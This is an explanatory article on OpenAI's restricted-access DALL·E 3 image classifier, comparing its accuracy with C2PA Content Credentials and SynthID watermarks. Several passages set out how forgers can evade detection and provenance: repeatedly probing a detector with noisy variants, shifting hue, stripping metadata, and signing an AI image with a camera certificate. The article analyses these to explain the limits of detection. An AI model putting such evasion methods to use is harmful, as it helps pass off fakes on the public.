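# OpenAI's DALL·E 3 image detection classifier and its restricted release to researchers

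## Why OpenAI built the classifier and limited who could use it

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI opened applications for access to a tool that estimates how likely an image is to have come from DALL·E 3, its image generator. In the post that introduced the tool, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply as the first testers, but the general public could not use it. The same day, OpenAI joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops an open standard for signed records of where a file came from.

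DALL·E 3 turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in autumn 2023, letting users request and revise images in conversation. Generators of this quality also make it easier to produce deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or audio clips made or altered with AI that show something that did not happen, such as a candidate taking a bribe. OpenAI had built filters into DALL·E 3 against violent and sexual content and had tried to make images of public figures less likely. A detector could help with images that got past these safeguards and with harmless ones later passed off as real.

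### Three ways to trace an AI image

Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the date and the name of the tool that made the picture. Anyone whose software supports the format can read it. But screenshots don't preserve metadata, and editing tools and platforms often remove it.

A watermark is a pattern, invisible to people but detectable by matching software, that the generator adds to the image itself. It carries less information than metadata but survives some edits that destroy metadata.

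A classifier doesn't require anything to be added to the image. Its developers train a neural network on many pictures from the generator and many from elsewhere, until it can score how strongly a new picture resembles the generator's output. The score is an estimate, and only people with access to the network can get one.

### From a text classifier to an image classifier

OpenAI had already released one detector to the public, with poor results. On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, the company put a free tool on the web that labelled text by how likely it was to be AI-written. Educators and others had been asking for such a tool, and other detectors were already circulating without clear statements of their limits. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the tool caught 26% of the AI-written passages in a "challenge set" of English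 texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, a teacher checking 100 essays, ten of them written by a chatbot, could expect about three correct flags and eight false ones.

OpenAI warned that its text classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, much worse outside English, and sometimes confidently wrong. It told users not to make the tool their main basis for a decision. On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the classifier, citing low accuracy. It later gave another reason, that people might rely on the tool for consequential decisions despite the stated limits. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the errors especially affected people writing in English as a second language.

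The day after the withdrawal, the White House published voluntary commitments that OpenAI and several other AI companies had signed. One was to develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, through watermarking, provenance (information about where a file came from and how it was made or edited), or both. The commitment did not cover text, which OpenAI had just failed to classify reliably. OpenAI has since said that it put audiovisual provenance first because audiovisual content is widely considered riskier.

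An image detector followed within three months. On 19 October 2023, in *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it was testing a "provenance classifier", which it described as a new internal tool. It reported very high accuracy in early tests but added that the tool could indicate only that an image was likely to have come from DALL·E, and did not yet allow definitive conclusions. OpenAI gave no release date. VentureBeat compared the new classifier with the failed text tool the same day, and OpenAI was evidently making the same comparison.

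### The case study for the Partnership on AI

OpenAI explained its thinking most fully in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, researchers, media organisations and civil society groups. It wrote the case study after the October 2023 announcement and before the classifier's launch. OpenAI supports the coalition's framework of good practice for synthetic media, and in the case study it described how it had tried to apply the framework's principle of disclosure to images.

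OpenAI began seriously discussing image provenance in early 2023. It wanted to reduce the harm that its own images might cause, including misinformation, sexual content involving minors and hateful imagery. It also wanted to give the public more context about images they come across, and to match or exceed what other companies had promised. It concluded that no existing technique was likely to meet all these goals.

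Metadata did best on openness, since in principle anyone who comes across a picture can read it, and it costs little to add. But OpenAI judged it "easily evaded, even by unsophisticated actors", because a screenshot is enough to remove it, and few browsers and platforms displayed it anyway. It had similar doubts about watermarks, which it thought a motivated adversary could evade fairly easily. A classifier looked more durable, because cropping or screenshotting a picture does not remove the traces that the network looks for. (Early in 2024 OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images as well, so it did not treat the methods as exclusive.)

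The classifier gave up visibility because it ran on OpenAI's servers, and people who came across a picture online could learn nothing from it unless OpenAI let them use it. The company acknowledged that it "would manage and determine access". The classifier therefore did least for the goal of informing the public. OpenAI mainly measured success by how much the tool would help it learn about misuse of its images and improve its own safety systems, which did not strictly require outside users.

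OpenAI kept access narrow mostly because of its experience with its text classifier. It concluded that users may disregard a provenance tool's limits, however clearly the developer states them, and end up with false confidence or wrong conclusions. It saw a significant risk that policymakers, journalists or consumers would also trust an image tool too much. The image classifier was new and experimental, and OpenAI did not want to overpromise. Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, a short summary of the case, likewise attributes the slow rollout to the withdrawal of the text classifier. Evasion is discussed less, though OpenAI accepted that building for durability against adversaries "trades off against openness and accessibility".

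OpenAI proposed to move cautiously until the benefits of provenance methods were "significantly greater than the risk of over-confidence". It admitted that it did not know how to tell when that would be, except that the methods would have to become harder to evade. This is a weak test, because a company that holds the only copy of a detector and sets no threshold in advance can keep delaying its wider release.

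OpenAI also did not know how much interest outsiders would have in the classifier, or which of them, if any, would benefit much from access. It complained, with some justification, that the Partnership's framework recommended disclosure but gave no guidance on what to do when accuracy and durability conflict with accessibility, or on who should receive a detection tool. OpenAI thought social media companies and academic researchers might be suitable recipients, and expected to launch the classifier in the first half of 2024 with trusted testers such as "journalists, platforms, and researchers".

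### The release of May 2024 and its terms

OpenAI launched the classifier in a year when elections affected about half the world's population. According to *OpenAI releases 'deepfake' detector to disinformation researchers* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star, AI audio and imagery had already affected campaigning and voting in places including Slovakia, Taiwan and India. In February, the large platforms had signed an agreement at the Munich Security Conference to fight deepfakes that deceive voters. The case study had listed the platforms among the likely testers, but Platformer's *Inside OpenAI's new plan for fighting deepfakes* reported that OpenAI was not yet sharing the classifier with services such as Facebook and Instagram. According to the same report, OpenAI hoped the tool would eventually serve as a check on uploads that arrive without provenance metadata.

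According to OpenAI's application page, *DALL·E Detection Classifier Access Program* (2024), admitted groups would submit images through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, and receive a true-or-false answer and a numerical score. OpenAI would also give researchers API credits. The company accepted applications from 7 May to 31 July 2024 and promised decisions on a rolling basis by 31 August.

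OpenAI asked for several kinds of research. Testers could try the classifier on unusual material, such as medical images and photorealistic simulations, look for bias, try to fool it with manipulated pictures, and compare its judgements with people's. They could study which decisions might come to depend on the tool, and write guidelines to help fact-checkers and others interpret its results. They could also use it to measure how common AI-generated images were in different parts of the internet.

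Sandhini Agarwal, who led OpenAI's work on trustworthy AI, told Platformer that the company needed to understand the tool much better before it was "let loose in the wild". She described the release to the New York Times as a way to "kick-start new research". She told the Wall Street Journal that changing an image's hue made the tool less effective. ZDNET's *OpenAI's new tool can detect its own DALL-E 3 AI images*, which relayed that interview, added that OpenAI hoped outside testers would help it fix such problems.

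OpenAI was also still studying how the classifier responded to different sets of images. Platformer reported a concern that it could wrongly flag pictures from non-Western countries, which might be scarce in its underlying data, as fake. Such an error would be especially harmful if a genuine photograph documented an abuse, because the abuser could cite the classifier's result to dismiss it.

There is evidence that other detectors have this problem. *TRIED*, a paper by anlen and Wojciak for the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a video of a Ghanaian politician in which darker skin tones and heavy compression hindered detection. It also reports that the datasets behind popular deepfake detectors consisted largely of Caucasian faces, and that content showing other groups was more likely to be labelled fake. Those tools look for manipulated faces and voices, whereas OpenAI's looked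 for images from one generator, so the findings make Agarwal's concern plausible but don't show that the DALL·E 3 classifier had the same fault. Her concern was a good reason to test the classifier before a wide release and to recruit testers from the countries concerned. The published terms listed bias as a research topic but reserved no places for them.

### Restriction against openness

One argument against a public detector is that its results can mislead people. The WITNESS paper gives several examples from a service that connects fact-checkers with forensic experts. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several publicly available detectors and got conflicting answers, including one that marked the original as manipulated. The experts, who had better tools, reached a conclusive result. In another case, online detectors flagged an authentic video of a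 former chief minister of Yangon, Myanmar, as fake. Most people who paste a picture into a website don't know to distrust a single score, as a fact-checker might, and OpenAI had seen the same thing happen with text.

The other danger is that forgers can probe the detector for images it misses. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) argues that detectors become easier to circumvent as they become more accessible. A forger who can query a detector without limit can make a small change to an image, perhaps adding a little random noise, submit it, and repeat until one version passes. If the detector catches 99.9% of versions, the forger needs about 1,000 tries on average, which a script can run easily. If it catches 98%, roughly the figure OpenAI reported for unaltered DALL·E 3 images, the forger needs about 50.

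That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but slight variations on one picture are not, so the real number could be higher. It could also be much lower, because OpenAI's tool returned a score as well as a yes or no, and a forger could use the score to see whether each change was moving the image in the right direction.

Restricting access is therefore reasonable in principle, but it can be done to many degrees. OpenAI's case study cites earlier work on this question by the Partnership on AI, which had held a workshop with WITNESS for roughly 50 organisations. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021), which reports on that work, distinguishes six levels of access. At the first and most open level, the developer releases everything, including source code and training data. The second is software that people run on their own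 computers, and the third is an online service open to anyone. The fourth is a secured service, where the host admits vetted users, watches for suspicious patterns of queries and can suspend accounts. The fifth is detection on demand, in which someone without access sends an item to a group that has it. At the sixth level, only the developer can use the tool.

On this scale, OpenAI moved the classifier in May 2024 from developer-only access to something close to a secured service. Leibowicz and colleagues favoured this kind of compromise when they recommended "goldilocks exposure". They did not think it was fully secure, since an intelligence agency could steal a reporter's password and use the account to test its forgeries. But the host might notice the spike in traffic and lock the account, whereas it could not cut off someone who had a copy of the software.

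Both groups of researchers also wanted things that OpenAI's terms did not include. Stray and colleagues argued that access means little without training, organisations that can vet users, and a way for people without access to get an item checked. Leibowicz and colleagues suggested giving civil society hubs a weaker, rate-limited version of a detector to share with groups they trust, while keeping the strongest version for the most serious cases. OpenAI instead asked for research proposals and chose among them itself, so a local newsroom that needed to check a suspicious picture on deadline had no obvious way to use the classifier.

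Restricting access to detectors hurts some countries more than others. Large technology companies build most of the strong detectors, and the journalists, courts and activists who need them are often in countries with few connections to those companies. Leibowicz and colleagues warned that restriction might work tolerably in wealthier countries and leave poorer ones with almost nothing. They also gave the counterargument that this could still be better than unrestricted access, which would probably make detectors useless everywhere. That argument depends on how quickly an open detector would become ineffective, and nobody has measured this for the DALL·E 3 classifier.

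Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the developer's claims. The access programme was supposed to address this, and OpenAI announced it as a way to enable "independent research". But the terms required research labs and nonprofits to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which OpenAI described as essential for "a controlled review of intended publications". The published terms did not specify whether the company could delay a paper or ask for changes. Such a review can have a legitimate purpose, such as keeping instructions for evading the classifier out of print, but it still gives OpenAI influence over what researchers publish about its product.

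Searches of preprints and the wider web in late 2026 found no published evaluation of the classifier by a group that OpenAI had given access. A more thorough search might find one, and OpenAI may have received unpublished findings. The public accuracy figures, though, come from OpenAI itself. The reasons for a limited trial were good in May 2024, but they would be more convincing if the trial had produced public results.

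### The same policy for text in 2026

By late 2026 OpenAI had released a public tool that checks images, audio and PDF files for embedded signals, but it again limited text detection to vetted users. It had been hesitant about text since at least August 2024, when it updated its May announcement to say that it had developed a text watermark but was still weighing alternatives. Translation or rewording by another AI model could defeat the watermark, and a detector might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

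Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable way. OpenAI responded on 5 October by announcing a watermark called textGrain, which slightly shifts the model's random choices between possible words so that software with the right key can find a pattern. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) justified a phased approach by saying that text watermarking and detection "remain early technologies with significant limitations".

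In the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 樊 (2026) reported that watermark detection in 400-token passages (a token is a word or part of a word) fell from 92% to 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the text, and to 17% after they replaced a quarter. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, told the newspaper that the watermark can provide a clue to a text's origin but cannot show how much of it a human wrote.

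The terms for the text detector are similar to those of 2024, but fewer kinds of organisations can apply. OpenAI's help pages invite applications from research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection, or how people understand the results, and the company reviews each case individually. This time it has named some of its partners: John Thickstun at Cornell University, Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich and the research institute INSAIT, and researchers at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies. Journalism nonprofits, which could apply for the image classifier, can apply for the text detector only if they do this kind of research. A business that turns on watermarking for its own product's text must still apply separately for the detector, and OpenAI currently treats applications for purposes other than research as outside the programme.

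## How accurate the classifier was and where it failed

For each image, the classifier gave testers a score and a true-or-false verdict. Tools of this kind normally return "true" when the score is above a cut-off chosen by the developer. A lower cut-off catches more DALL·E 3 images but also wrongly flags more images from other sources. Any accuracy figure therefore applies to one cut-off, and OpenAI did not publish the one it used.

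### How a network learns to recognise a generator

Developers don't specify which features such a network should use. Some clues, such as malformed hands, may be visible, but *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (Bai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that most recent detectors rely on traces people cannot see.

Colour is one source of such traces. Jia (2025), in *Secret Lies in Color*, repeatedly added noise to pictures, reduced the number of colours in each copy and averaged the results. This changed AI-generated pictures more than real ones, which suggests that the two differ in how evenly their colours are distributed.

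To detect generated pictures, Bai and colleagues instead hid part of each picture, had a generator fill the gap, and compared the result with the original. A generator tends to restore its own pictures more faithfully than real ones, so a close match suggests that the picture came from that generator or a similar one.

The method also showed how much traces vary between generators. The researchers set their detector to catch 95% of generated images and used one generator to fill the gaps. The detector wrongly flagged 10.8% of real pictures when the generated images came from that generator, and 67.8% when they came from the original DALL·E.

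OpenAI's classifier presumably used traces of some kind too, but OpenAI did not publish its architecture, training data or test set. Outsiders therefore can't tell which traces it used or how varied the test images were.

### The confusion with metadata

Videomaker's *OpenAI trials deepfake detector for DALL-E* said the classifier worked by reading metadata. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Deepfake Detector Can Spot Images Generated by DALL-E* and the Mozilla Foundation credited metadata for the classifier's success on DALL·E 3 images.

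The classifier does not work by reading C2PA metadata. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI announced the classifier and its C2PA membership in the same post, but the post presents them as separate approaches. C2PA is a shared standard for labelling files, while the classifier is one of OpenAI's new tools for recognising content from its own products. OpenAI was also already reporting test results for the classifier in October 2023, before it began attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024.

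C2PA metadata carries a cryptographic signature, so a valid record is strong evidence of where a file came from. A flag from the classifier is an estimate and will sometimes be wrong, so it deserves less weight.

### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI reported results twice, both times from internal tests of an early version.

| Images tested | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified DALL·E 3 images | over 99% accuracy | about 98% flagged |
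| DALL·E 3 images after common edits | over 95% accuracy | about 95–97% flagged |
| DALL·E 3 images after a hue change | no figure | 82% flagged |
| Images not made by AI | no separate figure | under about 0.5% flagged |
| Images from other generators | no figure | about 5–10% flagged |

OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 figures are not directly comparable. In 2023 it reported accuracy, which is normally the share of all images classified correctly and so depends on the mix of images in the test. In 2024 it reported the true positive rate, which is the share of DALL·E 3 images that the classifier correctly flags, and gave errors on other images separately. The lower figure in 2024, 98% compared with 99%, therefore doesn't show that the classifier got worse.

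The Star and Platformer gave the classifier's true positive rate as 98.8%, while OpenAI's post gave it as "~98%". At 98.8%, the classifier would miss 12 of every 1,000 DALL·E 3 images, compared with 20 at 98%. In October 2023, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had called the tool "almost 99 percent reliable", according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Developing ‘Provenance Classifier’ for GenAI Images* (2023).

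The May 2024 figures for edited images come from a chart accompanying OpenAI's post. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it can detect images made by its own software… mostly*, the success rate was around 95 to 97% after cropping, compression or a change in saturation, but 82% after a change in hue. Hypertext, a South African technology site, reported that moderate Gaussian noise (small random changes to each pixel) also reduced performance, but it gave no percentage.

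The hue result is the most worrying of these, because anyone can shift every colour in a picture with one slider in ordinary editing software. Doing so raises the share of DALL·E 3 images that the classifier misses from about one in 50 to almost one in five. OpenAI did not explain the drop in accuracy. One guess is that the network relied partly on relationships between colours, like the ones Jia measured.

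In October 2023, OpenAI reported that the classifier was still more than 95% accurate when text or cutouts from real images were placed over small parts of a picture. This result casts doubt on Engadget's later prediction that the tool would fail once someone covered a fake picture of a politician with angry text and a pasted-in eagle. Larger additions or several edits at once might still defeat the classifier, but OpenAI published no figures for either.

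OpenAI's figure allows up to one wrong flag in every 200 real pictures, although the company also wrote that the classifier "does not trigger for non-AI generated images". The error rate could also be much higher for some groups of pictures than the average suggests. If 5% of the real test pictures came from one region, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of those but only 0.25% of the rest, the overall rate would still be just under 0.5%. OpenAI gave no breakdown by region, so its figure does not settle the concern about pictures from non-Western countries.

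### The 5–10% figure for other generators

Many reports treated the last figure in the table as a poor detection rate. Engadget wrote that the system "only managed to successfully classify" 5 to 10% of images from other models, and ZDNET wrote that it could identify only that share. Government Technology's *How accurate is OpenAI at detecting AI-generated images?* described the same 5 to 10% as images the tool had accurately identified as AI-generated.

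OpenAI built this classifier to recognise only DALL·E 3 images. If it flags a picture from Midjourney, a rival generator, it has attributed the picture to the wrong source. The ideal rate of flagging other generators' images is therefore zero, and an increase from 5% to 10% would make the tool worse. Such low rates would be dismal for a general AI-image detector, which is meant to flag images from any generator.

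OpenAI's wording could make the classifier sound like an unfinished attempt to detect all images from other models. The company said that performance was "lower" at telling DALL·E 3 images from those of other models, and that the classifier "currently flags" 5 to 10% of other models' images.

On these figures, the classifier was at least ten times as likely to flag an image from another generator as it was to flag a real image. Generators with similar designs or training data may leave some of the same traces, which would explain part of the gap. Wrongly attributing another generator's image to DALL·E 3 can cause problems, for instance if an investigator asks OpenAI for records of an image that a competitor's model produced.

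### What a flag means in practice

Someone who uses the classifier usually wants to know how likely a flagged image is to have come from DALL·E 3. That probability is the classifier's precision, not its true positive rate, and it depends heavily on how common DALL·E 3 images are among those the user checks.

Suppose, for illustration, that a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 1% come from DALL·E 3, 9% from other generators, and 90% from cameras and other non-AI sources.

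| Origin | Images | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 10,000 | 98% | 9,800 |
| Other generators | 90,000 | 5–10% | 4,500–9,000 |
| Not AI-made | 900,000 | up to 0.5% | up to 4,500 |

If the error rate on non-AI images is at its limit of 0.5%, the platform gets between 18,800 and 23,300 flags, of which 9,800 are correct. Precision is therefore about 42–52%, and roughly half the flagged images did not come from DALL·E 3. The general formula is:

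precision = (d × t) ÷ (d × t + g × a + n × f)

Here *d*, *g* and *n* are the shares of images from DALL·E 3, other generators and non-AI sources, and *t*, *a* and *f* are the rates at which the classifier flags images from each.

Precision falls further when DALL·E 3 images are rarer. If they make up 0.1% of the million and all the rest are non-AI, the classifier correctly flags 980 images and wrongly flags up to 4,995. With 4,995 wrong flags, precision is about 16%, so about five out of six flags are false.

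These estimates are pessimistic because OpenAI reported 0.5% only as an upper bound on the false positive rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same rare case would produce about 1,000 false flags and a precision of about 50%. Precision is very sensitive to the false positive rate when most of the scanned pictures are genuine.

The classifier would do much better in a targeted check. If a fact-checker had narrowed a suspicious picture's origin to DALL·E 3 or a camera, each equally likely, a flag from the classifier would raise the probability of DALL·E 3 to at least 99.5%, assuming the picture resembles those in OpenAI's tests. If the alternative were another image generator, the probability would be about 91–95%.

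The absence of a flag is much less informative. In the example with 1,000,000 images, 10% are AI-made. Among the images the classifier leaves unflagged, the share is still between 8% and 9%, because it misses most images from generators other than DALL·E 3. A journalist would be seriously mistaken to treat a "false" verdict as evidence that a photograph is genuine.

### How people and other detectors perform

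People find DALL·E 3 images hard to recognise. Bai and colleagues had an AI model describe real pictures in detail and gave the descriptions to DALL·E 3, so that every real picture had a similar generated counterpart. They then asked people 100 questions about which images came from DALL·E 3. The average score was 72.33%, and individual scores ranged from 59% to 89%. Respondents found paintings and cartoons harder than realistic photographs of landscapes or people.

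OpenAI's classifier looks far more accurate than that, with one or two errors in every 100 images, but it was tested differently. Bai and colleagues paired their images because detectors can otherwise learn shortcuts. If most of the generated pictures in a collection show fantasy scenes and most of the real ones show streets, a detector can score well by recognising the subject. Existing detectors did significantly worse on the paired images than on older benchmarks. OpenAI did not disclose whether it had controlled for subject matter, so its figures could overstate the classifier's accuracy for the same reason.

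Other detectors have since done very well on DALL·E 3, and much worse on OpenAI's newer generators. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, compared their own detector, FOX, with existing ones on 14 generators that FOX had not seen in training. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI image a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. On their scale 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than a coin toss. A selection of their results shows the pattern:

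| Detector | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | Nano Banana Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | 100.0 | 90.7 | 97.3 |
| DINO-MAC | 100.0 | 81.1 | 94.2 |
| SIDA | 99.7 | 82.3 | 91.1 |
| B-Free | 99.5 | 73.1 | 96.7 |
| PatchCraft | 28.5 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

These numbers are AUC scores, not accuracy rates, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 98%. AUC measures how well a detector ranks fake images above real ones, and a detector can rank them perfectly but still make many errors if its cut-off is in the wrong place. PatchCraft's 28.5 means it usually gave real pictures a higher fake score than DALL·E 3 images, so DALL·E 3 images were not easy for every detector to identify.

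Some of the drop in scores from DALL·E 3 to GPT-Image-2 could be due to the test data, because the two sets of images came from different collections and were compared against different real pictures. That probably doesn't explain all of it. The four strongest detectors in the table still scored above 90 on the Nano Banana Pro images, which came from the same collection as the GPT-Image-2 images, so GPT-Image-2 seems to be harder to detect in its own right.

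None of these detectors targets a single generator, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues designed FOX to cope with unfamiliar generators. They warn that detectors adapted too closely to their training images memorise "generator-specific fingerprints that quickly become obsolete". OpenAI's classifier had to learn such fingerprints because its task was to distinguish DALL·E 3 images from all others. Even a perfect version should return "false" for an image from any later OpenAI model.

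Retraining could solve this, and it need not take much data or computing time. Bai and colleagues adapted their method to a new generator with fewer than 1,000 sample images and under two hours on one graphics chip. This roughly halved the share of real pictures wrongly flagged, from 47.9% to 23.6%, which is still far too high for practical use. OpenAI has a practically unlimited supply of its own images and could presumably do better, but would have to repeat the work for each new model.

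### The retirement of DALL·E 3

OpenAI began replacing DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's main image generator on 25 March 2025, less than seven months after it was due to finish choosing testers. The new default was GPT-4o's built-in image generation, and DALL·E remained available only through a separate option, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). Developers got the new technology in April 2025 and an improved version in December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*.

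OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the date DALL·E 3 would leave the API, and by November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown. Its successors are lasting even less time. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-Image-2 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after the date in the model's full name, 21 April 2026. More than ten months passed between OpenAI's first announcement of the DALL·E 3 classifier and its deadline for choosing testers, so a detector for GPT-Image-2 on the same schedule would reach outside researchers after the model had been withdrawn.

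The classifier could still help with old pictures, since DALL·E 3 images remain online and people can recirculate them. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), but DALL·E 3's share of newly made images must be close to zero. The precision formula therefore implies that almost every flag on a new image would be false, even if the classifier worked as well as it did in 2024.

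OpenAI has described other ways to trace its newer images. With GPT-4o, it introduced an internal search tool that uses technical attributes of generated images to help verify whether an image came from the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists C2PA metadata and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark as its provenance measures and doesn't mention a detection classifier.

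## How Content Credentials and watermarks record an image's origin

Developers deliberately add watermarks and Content Credentials, C2PA's name for its signed records, to record an image's origin. The DALL·E 3 classifier instead relied on traces that the generator left by accident. OpenAI has used Content Credentials since early 2024 and has combined them with watermarks since May 2026.

### How C2PA signs and checks a file

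The technical specification from C2PA (2026) sets out how software creates a credential. An image generator, for example, first writes statements about the file, such as when it made the picture and with which tool. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, these must include one on whether the file is new, as an AI-generated picture is, or an existing file that someone opened for editing.

The software then ties these statements to the picture with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte produces a different code, and making a second file with the same code is practically impossible.

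Next, the software lists the statements, adds a hash of each one, and signs the list with a private key that only the signer should hold. The matching public key is in a certificate that names the key's owner, like the certificates web browsers use to confirm a site's identity. The statements, the list and the signature together form a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. The software normally embeds the manifest in the image file.

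A program that checks the credential, called a validator, has three main jobs:

1. It recalculates the hashes. If someone has changed the picture or a statement, the codes no longer match.
2. It tests the signature with the public key. A failure means that someone altered the list after signing or used a different key.
3. It checks whether the certificate traces back to an issuer on a trust list, such as the one C2PA maintains, and whether the certificate was in force at the time of signing.

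The third check is necessary because anyone can make a certificate with any name on it and use it to produce a mathematically correct signature. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if its signature and contents pass their checks, and "trusted" only if the certificate also traces back to an accepted issuer.

Certificates expire, so signers can add a time-stamp from an independent authority to show that they signed while the certificate was current. Without a usable time-stamp, a credential stops validating when its certificate expires. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State, which passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

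### What a valid credential proves

A trusted credential shows who signed the file and that the signed parts have not changed since, but not that the picture is true. A photographer can stage a scene, and the camera will sign the result like any other photograph. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) likewise notes that a signature ties statements to a key without certifying that they are correct. Researchers at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

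A file can pass validation even after being changed, because the hash can leave out parts of it. The hash on Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS location, which C2PA permits so that people can remove private details later. When Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the location in a signed Pixel photograph with a false one, a C2PA-certified validator displayed the false location and gave no warning.

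### Nikon's revoked certificate

Someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph can remove the generator's credential or, more ambitiously, try to obtain a camera's credential for it. Adam Horshack showed that this second method works by signing an AI image with a Nikon Z6 III. The signature was genuine, but it wrongly identified the image as a photograph.

Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the image, Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

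The specification partly explains this. If a file contains no revocation information, C2PA makes it optional for the validator to look it up online. C2PA also intends old signatures to remain valid after a revocation if a trusted time-stamp shows that the signer made them beforehand. That protects people with genuine photographs, but it could also protect a forgery signed before the manufacturer discovered the problem.

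Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA is not ready for high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence. Their examples support caution about cameras, time-stamps and validators, but do not show that anyone can forge OpenAI's signature, and the researchers describe the underlying cryptography as well tested. A trusted OpenAI credential is therefore still good evidence that an image came from OpenAI, while a camera's credential is weaker evidence that an image is a real photograph.

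### OpenAI's credentials for DALL·E 3

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in February 2024. A validator can use this metadata to distinguish images made in ChatGPT from those made through the API. When OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee that May, it illustrated the system with a picture of a cat on a chair. The picture's metadata listed DALL·E as the tool, 5 May 2024 as the creation date and a conversion to WebP format.

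OpenAI acknowledged that people could remove the metadata or make deceptive images without it, but argued that they "cannot easily fake or alter this information". It expected that people would eventually look for such records routinely. OpenAI and Microsoft also launched a $2 million fund for AI education, partly to help people understand provenance standards.

By August 2024, ChatGPT users could edit DALL·E 3 images, so OpenAI extended the records to cover edits. In its example, a user had added a Santa hat to a pixel-art caterpillar on a leaf. The updated credential showed that someone had edited the image and how, along with the app and any format changes.

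When someone edits an image, C2PA treats the earlier version as an "ingredient" of the new one. The editing software copies the ingredient's manifest into the new file, then adds and signs its own. A validator can then follow the chain back to the original picture. If one program in the chain does not support the standard, its edits go unrecorded. C2PA (2025) therefore warns in a white paper that provenance "is not always complete".

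### How credentials disappear

Like taking a screenshot, resizing a picture or converting it to another format can remove its credential. The software rewrites the file's bytes and may drop the credential in the process. If it keeps the old credential without updating it, the hash no longer matches and the validator rejects the record.

Most upload paths also strip credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A DALL·E 3 picture can lose its credentials without anyone intending to deceive, because someone posts it and a friend saves a copy.

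C2PA partly addresses the loss of metadata by letting a developer keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and put a matching identifier in the picture as a watermark. If the file loses its metadata, a validator can read the watermark and retrieve the manifest, provided the watermark survived whatever removed the metadata. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising way to get reliable results.

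### What SynthID adds

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for images that have lost their credentials.

SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder slightly alters the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder checks for the resulting pattern. The decoder needs only the marked picture, not the original or the prompt. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, a company can add SynthID to any image generator without retraining it.

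A stronger watermark pattern survives more editing but is more likely to be visible. Adding more information to the pattern also makes it more likely to be visible. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. It can hide 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image, which is enough for an identifier but far too little for a full C2PA record.

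The researchers watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common kinds of edit, including changes to colour, noise, compression and shape. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the most severe edits. The table compares SynthID-O with WAM, the strongest rival overall.

| Marked images | SynthID-O detected | WAM detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 100% |
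| Edits of random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Edits at maximum strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined, at maximum strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID-O detected all the images after colour changes, even at maximum strength, to the precision reported. OpenAI's classifier caught only 82% of DALL·E 3 images after a hue change. The tests differed, but one would expect the watermark to do better because its designers can train the encoder to produce a pattern that survives editing, whereas a classifier has to rely on whatever traces the generator leaves.

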